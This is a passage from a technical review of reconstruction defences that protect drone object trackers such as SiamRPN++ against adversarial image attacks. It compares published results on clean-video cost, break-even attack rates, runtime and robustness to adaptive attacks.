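This loss uses the tracker's output on the clean frame as its reference, whereas AADN's loss uses the box drawn by a person. The dual-level network therefore needs no labels beyond those required to set up each template and search region. But if the tracker makes a mistake on the clean frame, the network learns to reproduce it, while AADN could in principle learn to correct it.

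Jia and colleagues trained the network on every tenth frame of the GOT-10k videos, which they attacked with Ad2Attack, CSA and TAP. They used only attacked frames as input. Research on still images gives some support for this choice. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) reports that a network trained to rebuild both clean and attacked images did worse than DISCO, which learns only from attacked ones.

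The weights of 500 and 700 bring terms of very different sizes to a similar scale, so they do not mean that features and pixels matter hundreds of times more than the tracker's output. The table shows how the choice of terms and weights affected the scores on 180 validation videos.

| Training loss | Precision | Success |
|---|---|---|
| All four terms, chosen weights | 61.7% | 49.7% |
| All four terms, every weight 1 | 51.8% | 32.4% |
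| Features only | 55.2% | 41.0% |
| Tracker outputs only | 53.2% | 35.8% |
| Pixels only | 52.0% | 34.4% |

Features are the most useful single reference, but the combination works much better. With every weight set to 1, the feature and pixel terms are probably too small to affect training much, which would explain why the result is close to that of using outputs alone.

Jia and colleagues also measured whether the loss terms change the network's weights in the same direction during training. The pixel term's direction had little in common with those of the two output terms, while the feature term's direction partly matched the other three. This fits the toy example, in which copying the colours accurately and producing a correct tracker score are different goals. Features may help because they lie between the colours and the score.

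The ablation doesn't test any three of the four terms together, so it can't show how much the feature term adds to the other three. The closest substitute is a comparison with the 2024 network, which had no such term, only a loss based on the structural similarity of features. Under TAP on UAV123, the 2024 network reached 67.6% precision and the dual-level network 71.8%.

According to the paper, Jia and colleagues retrained the 2024 network on the same three attacks for this comparison. However, all six of that network's SiamRPN++ scores under Ad2Attack match those in its original paper to three decimal places. Retraining would almost certainly have changed at least one of them. If the TAP scores also come from the original network, which was not trained on TAP, the four-point gap could be due to the training data rather than the feature term.

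### Does the best defence depend on the attacks used in training?

The dual-level paper also reruns LRR, which allows a direct comparison of two quite different reconstruction defences. The table shows SiamRPN++'s precision on UAV123, which is 79.0% on clean video without a defence.

| Attack | No defence | LRR | 2024 network | Dual-level network | Used to train the dual-level network? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
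| TAP | 47.9% | 55.4% | 67.6% | 71.8% | Yes |
| Ad2Attack | 51.9% | 65.4% | 74.8% | 74.1% | Yes |
| CSA | 44.0% | 75.6% | 77.9% | 79.5% | Yes |
| SPARK | 57.8% | 80.1% | 75.0% | 74.7% | No |

Across the paper's three trackers and three drone benchmarks, the dual-level network had higher precision than LRR in 26 of 27 comparisons on the three attacks used to train it. Under SPARK, which was not used in its training, LRR had higher precision in all nine comparisons.

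LRR was trained only on FGSM, not on any of these four attacks. Like FGSM, though, SPARK follows the gradient of the tracker's outputs while the video runs, so its perturbations may resemble LRR's training data more closely than the other three attacks' perturbations do. Each defence may simply do best against attacks that resemble its training data.

LRR recovers only 7.5 of the 31.1 points lost to TAP, although it nearly cancels the effects of RTAA, CSA and SPARK in its own paper. Strong results against several standard attacks therefore don't guarantee that a defence will work against another.

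Jia and colleagues attribute their better result under TAP to the design of their loss, but they also included TAP in their training data, and either difference could explain the gap. Separating these explanations would require training both defences on the same set of attacks and testing them on an attack left out of that set. A version of the dual-level network trained without TAP would be especially informative. AADN's result under DFA suggests that a defence can sometimes resist a feature-level attack without a feature loss or training examples of such attacks.

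LRR's performance is also uncertain because a rival group's rerun gave a different score. Chen and colleagues reported 81.8% precision for LRR under CSA on UAV123, while the dual-level paper reports 75.6%. The undefended tracker's scores differ by only 2.5 points (46.5% and 44.0%), so a slightly stronger attack seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. If Chen and colleagues' figure is right, LRR beats the dual-level network's 79.5% on this attack too. Under SPARK, the two papers' scores for LRR are close (79.3% and 80.1%), despite very different scores for the undefended tracker.

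The averages in the dual-level paper can also make the defence look better than it is. Across the four attacks, the defended SiamRPN++ keeps 95.8% of its clean precision on average, but three of those attacks were in the training data. Some of the attacks also did little damage even without a defence. CSA left another tracker, SiamAPN, with 93.8% of its clean precision on UAVTrack112, so raising this to 97.3% is weak evidence of how well the network works.

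The researchers also tried the defence on a drone that followed a runner and a scooter rider. Ad2Attack reduced the IoU to zero, and the defence restored it to about its normal level. The test shows that the system runs on real hardware, but it covers only two sample targets and an attack used in training.

### Protecting trackers the defence has not seen

All these networks were trained with SiamRPN++. If they also protect other trackers, an operator could add one to an existing drone or switch to a new tracker without retraining the network. The table shows precision for several cases where a network was used with a different tracker. A dash means the paper doesn't report the clean score. The dual-level results are for UAV123.

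| Defence | New tracker | Attack | Clean | Attacked | Defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AADN | SiamRPN | IoU attack | – | 69.9% | 73.4% |
| AADN | SiamMask | IoU attack | – | 73.0% | 75.4% |
| AADN | OCEAN | IoU attack | – | 81.8% | 84.3% |
| CMDN | SiamAPN | Ad2Attack | 76.5% | 34.3% | 69.4% |
| CMDN | HiFT | Ad2Attack | 78.7% | 39.9% | 65.2% |
| CMDN | Aba-ViTrack | IoU attack | 86.4% | 80.5% | 83.2% |
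| Dual-level | SiamAPN | Ad2Attack | 76.5% | 24.8% | 71.6% |
| Dual-level | SiamAPN | SPARK | 76.5% | 33.7% | 71.8% |
| Dual-level | SiamAPN | TAP | 76.5% | 33.7% | 65.5% |
| Dual-level | SiamMask | SPARK | 79.0% | 48.4% | 73.1% |
| Dual-level | SiamMask | TAP | 79.0% | 53.8% | 68.9% |

Wu and colleagues describe AADN's transfer to other trackers as excellent, but AADN adds only 2.4 to 3.5 points there, compared with 18 points of precision for SiamRPN++ on OTB100 under the same IoU attack. The attack may have damaged the other trackers less, leaving less to recover. But weak transfer would also make sense, because AADN learned only to produce images that lead SiamRPN++ to the right answer, and another tracker may respond to those images differently.

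CMDN and the dual-level network transfer better in these tests, although most of the attacks are different. CMDN recovers over 80% of the precision that SiamAPN loses to Ad2Attack, and about 65% of the loss for HiFT, a transformer-based drone tracker. The result for Aba-ViTrack, another transformer tracker, is less informative because the IoU attack lowered its precision by only six points.

Precision alone overstates how well the dual-level network transfers to SiamAPN. On UAVDT under the TAP attack, the defended tracker regains 92% of its clean precision but only 71% of its clean success, so a follow-me drone could still misjudge its distance from its target.

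These results don't show that the dual-level network works with newer tracker designs. Its output loss needs a classification map and a regression map, but some transformer trackers predict the corners of the box directly. Jia and colleagues say they would have to redesign this part of the loss to train the network with such a tracker.

### Do the tracker's outputs belong in the loss?

Not all newer defences follow this approach. The diffusion defence DiffDf uses three loss terms, none of which compares the tracker's final scores or boxes. According to its 2025 paper, one preserves colours and texture, another keeps the features of a pre-trained network similar, and the third preserves local structure, such as edges and shapes.

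Results for CSA on the search region of OTB100 can be roughly compared across papers, because the attacks all target SiamRPN++ and the undefended scores are within two points of each other.

| Defence | Precision without defence | Precision with defence | What the training compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| AADN | 49.1% | 76.6% | Tracker outputs with the correct labels |
| CMDN | 49.1% | 83.6% | Rebuilt image, guided by tracker features |
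| Resizing to 0.7 | 47.2% | 84.6% | Nothing, because it has no training |
| DiffDf | 48.6% | 85.7% | Colours, features and local structure |
| LRR | 47.2% | 89.4% | Colours |

The two highest-scoring defences were trained without comparing the tracker's outputs, while the lowest-scoring one was trained only by comparing them. The choice of loss may explain the difference in scores, but so may the defences' size, training attacks and use of earlier frames. For instance, AADN was trained on changes of at most 5 levels, which may have been too small to prepare it for CSA.

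Ordinary resizing also beats both AADN and CMDN here, though at a setting that happens to suit CSA. Neither paper compares its network with resizing, so it's unclear how much of their benefit comes from what the networks learned about tracking and how much from smoothing the image.

The tracker's outputs may still be useful as one of several loss terms, as in the dual-level network. That network's ablation shows that outputs alone make a poor reference, but it doesn't test removing only the output term.

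## What do the defences cost when there is no attack?

A defence that runs on every flight affects tracking even when there is no attack. In published tests, reconstruction defences usually lower a tracker's precision on clean video by zero to six points. Expected average overlap (EAO) can fall further, by up to a third. The defences also take time to run, and on a drone's small computer the lower frame rate may do more harm than the lost precision.

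### Clean scores

Scores are comparable only within a row of the table, where the tracker and videos are the same, because trackers, videos and test set-ups differ between rows. For AADN, the table shows results with the template, the search region or both cleaned. The "2024 network" is the reconstruction network with the attack alarm, and the dual-level network is its successor.

| Tracker | Benchmark and score | No defence | With a defence | Source |
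|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiamRPN++, ResNet-50 | OTB100 precision | 91.4% | JPEG at quality 90: 90.1%; DiffPure, 50 steps: 88.2%; LRR: 87.8%; DISCO: 86.0%; resizing to 0.7: 85.9%; fine-tuned on CSA: 84.3%; fine-tuned on PGD: 81.8% | Chen and colleagues |
| | UAV123 precision | 79.5% | Fine-tuned on PGD: 79.4%; LRR: 79.3%; DISCO: 79.1%; fine-tuned on CSA: 76.8% | |
| | VOT2019 EAO | 0.277 | LRR: 0.262; fine-tuned on CSA: 0.251; DISCO: 0.249; fine-tuned on PGD: 0.218 | |
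| SiamRPN++, MobileNetV2 | OTB100 precision | 85.5% | LRR: 85.6%; DISCO: 82.9%; fine-tuned on CSA: 79.4%; fine-tuned on PGD: 77.7% | |
| | UAV123 precision | 80.3% | LRR: 79.1%; fine-tuned on PGD: 77.9%; fine-tuned on CSA: 74.8%; DISCO: 74.6% | |
| | VOT2019 EAO | 0.267 | Fine-tuned on CSA: 0.263; LRR: 0.240; fine-tuned on PGD: 0.202; DISCO: 0.175 | |
| SiamRPN++ | OTB100 precision | 90.5% | AADN, template: 88.4%; CMDN: 85.6%; AADN, both: 85.0%; AADN, search region: 84.7% | Wu and colleagues; *CMDN* |
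| | VOT2018 EAO | 0.352 | AADN, template: 0.343; CMDN: 0.283; AADN, both: 0.248; AADN, search region: 0.245 | |
| | LaSOT success | 49.6% | AADN, template: 50.1%; AADN, both: 45.5%; AADN, search region: 43.2% | |
| | UAV123 precision | 80.4% | CMDN: 77.6% | |
| SiamRPN++ | UAVTrack112 precision | 81.5% | 2024 network: 80.8%; dual-level: 78.8% | Jia and colleagues (2024 network; dual-level network) |
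| | UAV123 precision | 79.0% | Dual-level: 77.3%; 2024 network: 77.2% | |
| | UAVDT precision | 82.1% | 2024 network: 82.7%; dual-level: 80.5% | |
| SiamAPN | UAVTrack112 precision | 81.2% | Dual-level: 80.0% | |
| | UAV123 precision | 76.5% | Dual-level: 72.8% | |
| | UAVDT precision | 70.8% | Dual-level: 71.5% | |
| SiamMask | UAVTrack112 precision | 79.4% | Dual-level: 79.0% | |
| | UAV123 precision | 79.0% | Dual-level: 78.2% | |
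| | UAVDT precision | 80.3% | Dual-level: 83.1% | |

When there is no attack, the drop in a tracker's score from a defence on one dataset doesn't reliably predict the drop on another. Fine-tuning on PGD lowers the ResNet-50 tracker's score by 9.6 points on OTB100 but only 0.1 on UAV123. LRR lowers the same tracker's precision by 3.9 points on NFS at 30 frames per second, 1.7 on TrackingNet and 0.1 on LaSOT. The drop also depends on the tracker. On UAV123, DISCO lowers the score by 0.4 points with ResNet-50 and 5.7 with MobileNetV2.

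Differences of a point or less may be due to chance. When Chen and colleagues lowered the JPEG quality from 98 to 90 in steps of two, precision on OTB100 was 90.8%, 89.6%, 90.2%, 89.7% and 90.1%. Stronger compression should not improve tracking, so the fluctuations are probably noise. LRR's loss of 0.2 points on UAV123 is therefore hard to distinguish from no loss.

Some papers understate how much their defences reduce performance when there is no attack. The abstract of the dual-level paper claims robustness "without sacrificing" this performance, but "with little loss" would be a fairer description. Across three trackers and three benchmarks, precision and success scores with the network are between 95% and 103% of the clean scores, and 14 of the 18 scores fall. Precision falls by about one point on average, and by 3.7 points for SiamAPN on UAV123.

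Jia and colleagues describe the dual-level network's predecessor as working "without compromising" tracking on clean frames, and it comes closer to that than the newer network does. It lowers SiamRPN++'s score by 0.7 points on UAVTrack112 and 1.8 on UAV123, and raises it by 0.6 on UAVDT. The dual-level network protects better against feature-level attacks, but SiamRPN++ scores about two points lower with it than with the predecessor on UAVTrack112 and UAVDT.

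Wu and colleagues discuss AADN's performance loss more directly. They describe the loss from cleaning the search region as limited, but they also point out the large drop in EAO on VOT2018 and try to explain it.

### Where the loss comes from

Resizing lowers precision because it removes real detail, but the loss does not grow steadily. Shrinking the image to 0.9 of its size and enlarging it again lowers precision on OTB100 from 91.4% to 86.5%. Shrinking it to 0.5 lowers precision only a little further, to 85.3%, and the next steep fall is at 0.1, to 69.9%. One possible reason is that a few videos are so difficult that even slight blurring makes the tracker lose the target.

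LRR uses earlier frames to recover some of the lost detail. Using five frames instead of one in its reconstruction part, STIR, raises precision on clean OTB100 video from 86.5% to 88.1% and EAO on VOT2019 from 0.237 to 0.268. Adding the word for the target helps under attack but slightly lowers EAO on clean VOT2019 video, from 0.270 with learned shifts but no word to 0.262 with the full LRR.

Training only on attacked frames may also reduce accuracy on clean video. On NFS at 30 frames per second, the ResNet-50 tracker with LRR has lower precision on clean video (56.0%) than under RTAA (56.5%), CSA (58.0%) or SPARK (59.3%). Jia and colleagues, who trained the dual-level network in the same way, expected that a network able to repair attacked frames would leave clean ones intact. Adding some clean frames to the training data would test whether their absence reduces accuracy, though it might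 weaken the protection against attacks.

Wu and colleagues suggest a different explanation for AADN. In their view, its output differs slightly from natural images, so cleaning only the search region makes it harder to match with the untouched template. Cleaning both should restore the match, and on LaSOT it raises success from 43.2% to 45.5%. That is still 4.1 points below the undefended score, so the mismatch explains only part of the loss. On OTB100, cleaning both recovers 0.4 of the 5.5 points of success lost by cleaning the search region alone.

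Cleaning only the template also creates a mismatch, but it harms tracking only slightly. The template's errors stay the same throughout the video, whereas the search region's errors can change from frame to frame and shift the best match. This could explain why cleaning the search region harms tracking so much more, but Wu and colleagues did not measure how the errors vary.

The scoring method makes some losses look much larger than others. With AADN on the search region, average overlap on VOT2018 while the tracker is on target falls only from 0.601 to 0.581, but the failure rate rises from 0.29 to 0.51. *Towards Effective and Efficient Adversarial Defense with Diffusion Models* reports 59 lost targets for a rate of 0.276 on the same videos, which implies that AADN raises the number from about 62 to 109. Each lost target lowers EAO sharply, so EAO falls by 30%.

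CMDN shows the same pattern more mildly. Overlap hardly changes, but the failure rate rises from 0.29 to 0.393 and EAO falls by 20%. These extra failures matter more for a drone than slightly less accurate bounding boxes, so the fall in EAO is a useful warning even though precision on OTB100 drops by only about five points.

### How often must attacks happen for a defence to pay off?

A defence that lowers clean accuracy is still worth running if attacks are frequent enough. Suppose an attacker alters a share p of all videos. The defence costs c points on each clean video and gains g points on each attacked one, so its average effect is

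p · g − (1 − p) · c.

This is positive when

p > c / (c + g).

For LRR on OTB100, c is 91.4 − 87.8 = 3.6 points. Under RTAA, LRR raises precision from 32.7% to 86.9%, so g is 54.2 points and the break-even rate is 3.6 / (3.6 + 54.2), or about 6%. Under the IoU attack, g is only 9.4 points, so the break-even rate is 28%. The table gives the break-even rates for five defences, calculated from Chen and colleagues' results for SiamRPN++ with ResNet-50 on OTB100.

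| Defence | Clean loss (points) | RTAA | IoU attack | CSA | SPARK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 90 | 1.3 | 4% | 52% | 10% | 7% |
| LRR | 3.6 | 6% | 28% | 8% | 16% |
| DISCO | 5.4 | 9% | 67% | 13% | 25% |
| Resizing to 0.7 | 5.5 | 16% | 64% | 13% | 23% |
| Fine-tuned on PGD | 9.6 | 35% | 91% | 39% | Never |

Fine-tuning on PGD never pays off against SPARK because it makes the tracker worse both with and without the attack.

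The defence with the lowest break-even rate isn't always the best choice. Under RTAA, JPEG breaks even at a lower attack rate than LRR, but LRR, which loses 2.3 points more on clean video, recovers 20.8 points more on attacked video. By the same formula, LRR overtakes JPEG once about 10% of videos are under attack. Between 4% and 10%, JPEG gives the higher average precision of the two, and below 4% it is better to use neither.

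On UAV123, LRR's break-even rate is about 0.5% under RTAA, CSA and SPARK and 2.4% under the IoU attack. These low rates depend on the small measured loss of 0.2 points, but if the true loss were one point, the rate under RTAA would still be only 2.7%. LRR therefore looks worth using on drone video if speed doesn't matter and the attacker doesn't adapt to it. An attacker who does adapt reduces g and so raises the break-even rate.

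The calculation assumes that each video is either clean or under attack throughout, but an attack on part of a video can do disproportionate damage. In 2024 tests by Jia and colleagues, their stronger version of Ad2Attack lowered the precision of SiamRPN++ on UAV123 by 48.4 points when it covered the whole video and by 31.7 points when it covered one continuous half. Attacking half of the frames thus caused about two-thirds of the damage, presumably because the tracker did not always find the target again.

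Splitting the attack into two shorter periods, still covering half of the frames, increased the loss to 33.0 points. Two periods did more damage than one in all six combinations of attack and benchmark. If attackers act in bursts, a defence can therefore be worth using at a lower share of attacked frames than these rates suggest.

Average precision also gives a frame lost to an attacker the same weight as one lost to a blurred image. An operator may consider the loss to an attacker much worse, since the attacker can choose the moment when it does most harm. If that loss is w times as bad, the break-even rate becomes c / (c + w · g). With w = 10, LRR's break-even rate on OTB100 under the IoU attack falls from 28% to about 4%.

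### How strong should a defence be?

An operator can use the same formula to choose a setting. On OTB100, resizing to 0.4 instead of 0.7 raises average precision under the four attacks by 2.7 points but lowers precision on clean video by another 3.2 points. The 0.4 setting is better only if more than half of all videos are under attack, so 0.7 is more sensible for ordinary use.

Image classifiers show a similar trade-off. *PurSAMERE* (2026), a paper on a method that purifies images before classification, reports these results for three strengths, under an attack that takes the purification into account:

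| Purification setting | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.2% | 48.2% |
| 2.5 | 88.5% | 63.4% |
| 3 | 85.7% | 69.1% |

Raising the setting from 2 to 2.5 lowers accuracy on clean images by about 2.7 points and raises accuracy under attack by 15.2. Going from 2.5 to 3 lowers clean accuracy by about the same amount but adds only 5.7 points under attack. The first increase improves overall accuracy when at least 15% of images are under attack, and the second when at least 33% are. A developer who reports only accuracy under attack would naturally pick the strongest setting, even though it suits few real situations.

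### Running the defence only after an alarm

An operator could also leave the defence off until an alarm detects an attack. The clean loss then applies only to false alarms, and the gain only to attacks that the alarm catches. If f is the false-alarm rate and d the detection rate, the break-even rate becomes roughly

f · c / (f · c + d · g).

On UAV123, the 2024 network lowers the tracker's score by 1.8 points on clean video and raises it by 22.9 under Ad2Attack, so running it all the time improves the average score once the attack rate exceeds about 7%. If it runs only when its alarm goes off, the break-even rate falls to about 0.4%, given the alarm's false-alarm rate of 4.23% and detection rate of about 93%.

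This estimate is optimistic because it treats frames as independent. A few missed frames in a row could make the tracker lose the target, and switching the defence on and off would alternate between rebuilt and original images, which could disturb the matching. An alarm can recover at most 1.8 points of precision here, so it would be more useful with a defence such as AADN on the search region, which reduces performance on clean video much more.

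This alarm would also save no reconstruction time, because it needs the rebuilt frame for its comparison. A faster system would need an alarm that works without reconstruction.

Chen and colleagues propose a simpler way to save time: skipping the defence when the predicted box overlaps the previous one enough. They report that the defence could be skipped on 25% of frames while keeping the overlap at 85% or more. LRR's average time would fall from 39 to about 29 milliseconds per frame. The rule assumes that an attack causes a sudden jump, so a slow drift or a gradually shrinking box might not trigger the defence.

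### How long do the defences take?

The table shows how much time each defence adds to SiamRPN++ on a desktop computer or workstation. Wu and colleagues measured AADN, *CMDN* gives the figure for its own network, and Chen and colleagues measured the others. The tracker alone took about 9 milliseconds per frame in the AADN and CMDN tests and about 16 in Chen and colleagues' tests. The last column includes the tracker's time and assumes the tracker starts after the defence finishes.

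| Defence | Added time per frame | Frames per second with the tracker |
|---|---|---|
| AADN, template | 0.3 ms | 104 |
| AADN, search region | 4.9 ms | 70 |
| AADN, both | 5.4 ms | 68 |
| CMDN | 8.8 ms | 55 |
| STIR | 34 ms | 20 |
| LRR | 39 ms | 18 |
| DiffPure, 1 step | 146 ms | 6 |
| RTAA's own defence | 215 ms | 4 |
| DiffPure, 10 steps | 742 ms | 1.3 |
| DiffPure, 50 steps | 3,391 ms | 0.3 |

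The AADN paper's figure of 5 milliseconds is accurate for a desktop graphics card. Chen and colleagues report that LRR runs at about 25 frames per second, but that counts only the defence. LRR and the tracker together take 55 milliseconds per frame, too long for a camera that delivers a frame every 33 milliseconds. The *CMDN* paper lists 26 frames per second for LRR with the tracker, so the two may run faster on other hardware.

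DiffPure is too slow for live tracking even with a single step, but *Towards Effective and Efficient Adversarial Defense with Diffusion Models* reports more than 30 frames per second for DiffDf, another diffusion-based defence. Chen and colleagues give no times for resizing and JPEG compression, but both are standard image operations that need far less computation than these networks.

### What a lower frame rate does to tracking

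When a tracker runs more slowly, the target moves further between processed frames. A cyclist crossing the picture at 600 pixels per second moves 15 pixels between frames at 40 frames per second and 50 pixels at 12. If the search region extends 100 pixels to either side of the last box, the cyclist's movement uses up 50% of that margin at the slower rate, compared with 15% at the faster one. A small error in the last box is then more likely to leave the target outside the crop.

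The NFS videos give some idea of the effect of a lower frame rate. Without an attack or a defence, the precision of SiamRPN++ with ResNet-50 is 11.3 points lower at 30 frames per second than at 240. This is about three times the loss that LRR causes on OTB100 at an unchanged frame rate. Going from 240 to 30 frames per second adds 29 milliseconds between frames, while going from 40 to 12 adds 58, so the loss on a drone could be larger, although it would depend on how fast the target moves across the picture.

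The clean scores reported for these defences normally leave out the accuracy lost to missed frames, because benchmark software waits for the tracker to finish each frame before supplying the next. A camera keeps supplying frames while the tracker is still working, so a slow defence loses accuracy from missed frames as well as from reconstruction. A test that delivers frames in real time would measure both losses.

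Delay also affects the drone's movements. When processing takes 83 milliseconds, a target moving at 5 metres per second travels 42 centimetres before the box is ready, compared with 13 centimetres when processing takes 25 milliseconds. A slower tracker may also be more vulnerable to Banshee, which uses sound to turn the camera and works better at lower frame rates.

### Tests on drones

Jia and colleagues tested the dual-level network with SiamRPN++ on a drone that carried a Jetson AGX Xavier computer. The defence slowed the tracker from 40 frames per second to 12, which raised the time per frame from 25 to 83 milliseconds. They say further optimisation could reduce this delay.

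They compare this with an increase of 243% for LRR. That figure may not have been measured on the drone, because it closely matches the ratio of Chen and colleagues' workstation times, which were 39 milliseconds for the defence and 16 milliseconds for tracking. If the same ratio held on the drone, LRR would also run at about 12 frames per second.

The flight tests don't show how the defence would affect tracking when there is no attack. They compared normal tracking without the defence to tracking under Ad2Attack, with and without the defence. Under attack, the defence restored tracking of a runner and a scooter rider despite the low frame rate.

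CMDN was faster in its onboard test, which used a different computer and a different tracker. *CMDN* reports 27 frames per second on a Jetson Orin with 16 gigabytes of memory and a 25-watt power limit. That is close to the rate of an ordinary 30-frame-per-second camera. The tracker, SiamAPN, ran at 65 frames per second by itself, so CMDN added about 22 milliseconds per frame, compared with 9 on the desktop. A defence's speed on a desktop can therefore be a misleading guide to its speed on a drone. The paper also reports that the defence worked reliably in real-world drone tests.

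To defend transformer trackers, Jia's doctoral thesis (University of Massachusetts Dartmouth, 2026) combines reconstruction with a search region that adapts its size or position. According to the abstract, the system maintains accuracy on clean data and works in tests on real drones. The abstract gives no figures for accuracy or speed, and the full text is under embargo.

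## Do the defences hold against an attacker who knows about them?

The evidence so far suggests that the defences hold only partly against an attacker who knows about them. When Wu and colleagues retrained an attack against AADN and the tracker together, AADN kept about half of its benefit. CMDN kept nearly all of its benefit in similar tests, but those tests were probably too weak to settle the question. The papers on LRR and the dual-level network report no such test.

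### How a poor defence can look perfect

Suppose the simplified tracker with 1,000 inputs has a defence that replaces each pair of neighbouring inputs with their average. If the two inputs in each pair have weights of 0.019 and −0.001 and equal values in the clean picture, averaging leaves the target's score at 5.0 and the lookalike's at 4.2.

An attacker who ignores the defence lowers the first input of each pair by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1. Without the defence, each pair lowers the score by 0.002, so 500 pairs lower it from 5.0 to 4.0. With the defence, the two shifts cancel and the score stays at 5.0.

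An attacker who knows about the averaging instead lowers both inputs in each pair. Each pair then changes the score by −0.0019 + 0.0001 = −0.0018, or −0.9 in total. The target's score falls to 4.1, and the tracker picks the lookalike. The adapted attack gets past a defence that had appeared perfect and still does nine tenths of the original damage.

Reconstruction networks do far more than average pairs, but their tests have the same problem. Testing with an attack computed on the tracker alone measures only how well the defence removes that perturbation. The defence may not remove other perturbations within the same budget.

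### Misleading gradients

Some defences also make it hard to find the better perturbation. If JPEG rounds the strength of a wave pattern to multiples of 10, both 14 and 14.1 become 10. The tiny change has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and gives the attacker no direction. The defence is still vulnerable, because a larger change, to 16, would get through as 20.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences for image classifiers from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on misleading gradients. Their new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. They described three causes of misleading gradients: operations such as rounding that destroy the gradient, random operations that change it on every run, and long chains of computation that make it vanish or explode.

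Attackers have standard ways around these obstacles. One, called BPDA, runs the real defence on the image but uses a smooth substitute when it computes the gradient. The substitute can simply return its input, because a cleaned image looks much like the original. Another, called EOT, deals with randomness by averaging the gradient over K runs:

g = (1/K) · Σ ∂L(D_k(x + δ)) / ∂δ,

where D_k is the defence with its k-th set of random choices, followed by the model under attack. With 20 runs, the random error in the gradient shrinks by a factor of √20, or about 4.5.

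Diffusion purification is hard to test because it combines random noise with a long chain of denoising steps. Pei and colleagues compare several attacks on the small CIFAR-10 images, each with a budget of 8 levels. The PGD version follows a recommendation from Lee and Kim's 2023 re-evaluation of diffusion defences. The table shows the classifier's accuracy as a percentage.

| Defence | No attack | BPDA with EOT | AutoAttack | PGD with EOT |
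|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 90.1 | 81.5 | 63.6 | 56.8 |
| Pei and colleagues' diffusion method | 93.2 | 86.7 | 80.5 | 59.4 |
| Adversarial training | 88.5 | – | 63.4 | 65.9 |

DiffPure's accuracy varies by almost 25 points between the attacks in the table, although all of them are meant to account for the defence. Cao and colleagues had measured 87.5% with an attack that did not account for the defence. The choice of attack also changes the ranking, as the newer diffusion method is 17 points more accurate than adversarial training under AutoAttack but more than six points less accurate under PGD with EOT.

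An adaptive test can therefore still be too weak. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose creators had tried to test them adaptively (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2020).

### What a fair test requires

For a tracker with a reconstruction defence, a convincing test would meet at least these conditions:

- The attack targets the defence and tracker as one system, with a substitute for any step that blocks the gradient and averaging if the defence is random.
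- It runs until further steps stop helping, and the researchers also try an attack that uses no gradients.
- The final score uses the most damaging perturbation found, including those from the ordinary attack. Someone who knows the defence can always fall back on the ordinary attack, so knowledge can't make the attacker weaker.
- A very large budget drives accuracy to almost zero. If it doesn't, the attack is probably failing to find perturbations that exist.

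LRR rebuilds each frame from up to five frames, and the attacker may control all of them. A full test would let the attacker plan a perturbation across those frames instead of treating each one separately.

Such tests take a lot of computation. Pei and colleagues ran 200 PGD steps with 20 random runs per step, or 4,000 gradient computations per image, and tested only 512 images. They also had to simplify their method to fit its full gradient in the memory of a 24-gigabyte graphics card. The same procedure on UAV123, which has about 112,500 frames, would take 450 million gradient computations. A defence without randomness would need only one run per step, but 200 steps per frame would still take more than 22 million computations.

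### AADN loses much of its benefit

Wu and colleagues joined AADN and SiamRPN++ into one network and retrained the CSA and DFA generators to attack it. They also ran the IoU attack using the combined network's output. *CMDN* reports adaptive versions of CSA, the IoU attack and Ad2Attack. The table shows percentage success on OTB100, where the undefended tracker scores 69.5% on clean video. A dash means the paper reports no such test.

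| Attack and altered input | No defence | AADN, ordinary | AADN, adaptive | CMDN, ordinary | CMDN, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSA, template | 52.7 | 66.5 | 65.0 | 62.8 | 62.5 |
| CSA, search region | 34.9 | 56.1 | 46.1 | 62.7 | 61.4 |
| CSA, both | 32.4 | 55.9 | 40.3 | 62.4 | 61.6 |
| DFA, template | 46.7 | 61.2 | 60.6 | – | – |
| DFA, search region | 33.6 | 56.0 | 48.6 | – | – |
| DFA, both | 35.5 | 55.5 | 42.4 | – | – |
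| Ad2Attack, search region | 25.9 | – | – | 45.9 | 44.2 |
| IoU attack, search region | 49.9 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 60.3 | 61.3 |

When CSA alters the search region, AADN adds 21.2 points against the ordinary attack and 11.2 against the retrained one. When CSA alters both inputs, the gain falls from 23.5 points to 7.9, about a third of its original size. On LaSOT, the gain against search-region attacks falls from 17.9 points to 8.1.

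AADN holds up much better on the template. Retraining CSA lowers its score by only 1.5 points, and retraining DFA lowers it by 0.6. One possible reason is that an attacker who can alter only the template has a single image to work with, but the generators may also have trained poorly on this task.

Because AADN gains less against retrained CSA, attacks must be more common before it is worth using. Cleaning the search region lowers success by 5.5 points on clean OTB100 video. By the break-even formula, this is worthwhile once about 21% of videos are attacked with ordinary CSA, or 33% with retrained CSA. When both inputs are attacked and cleaned, the break-even rate is 18% for ordinary CSA and 39% for retrained CSA.

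On VOT2018, AADN seems to raise the failure rate when the attack is retrained. Under CSA on the search region, the rate is 1.147 without a defence, 0.927 with AADN against the ordinary attack, and 1.573 with AADN against the retrained one. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which the boxes fit better but the tracker loses the target more often.

It is more likely that 1.147 is the undefended rate for the template, as part of the apparent swap in the paper's table. If the undefended rate for the search region is the 2.074 that *CMDN* gives, AADN lowers the failure rate by about a quarter even against the retrained attack. The EAO scores are consistent with this reading. Under retrained CSA, they rise from 0.069 without a defence to 0.104 with AADN. The fit of the boxes hardly changes, so EAO should have fallen if the tracker had lost the target much more often.

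### An adaptive attack that does no harm

The adaptive IoU attack did less damage than the ordinary one on all three benchmarks. A comparison with AADN's scores on clean video shows how weak it was:

| Test, with AADN on the search region | Clean video | Ordinary IoU attack | Adaptive IoU attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTB100 success | 64.0% | 61.8% | 62.7% |
| LaSOT success | 43.2% | 38.6% | 43.2% |
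| VOT2018 EAO | 0.245 | 0.265 | 0.334 |

On LaSOT the adaptive attack had no effect at all, and on VOT2018 the tracker did considerably better under attack than on clean video.

Wu and colleagues attribute this to a shortcut in the attack, which searches for new noise only on some frames and otherwise reuses noise from earlier ones. They argue that because AADN keeps the overlap high, the attack keeps reusing noise that has already failed.

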